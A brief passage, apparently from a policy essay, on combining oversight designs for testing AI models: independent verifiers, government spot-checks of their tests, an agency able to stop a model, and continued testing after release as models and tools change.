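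These designs can be combined. For example, independent verifiers could do most of the testing, government scientists could repeat a random sample of those tests, and an agency could keep the power to stop a model. Testing would have to continue after release, because developers often change a model and the tools it can use, and old results may no longer apply.
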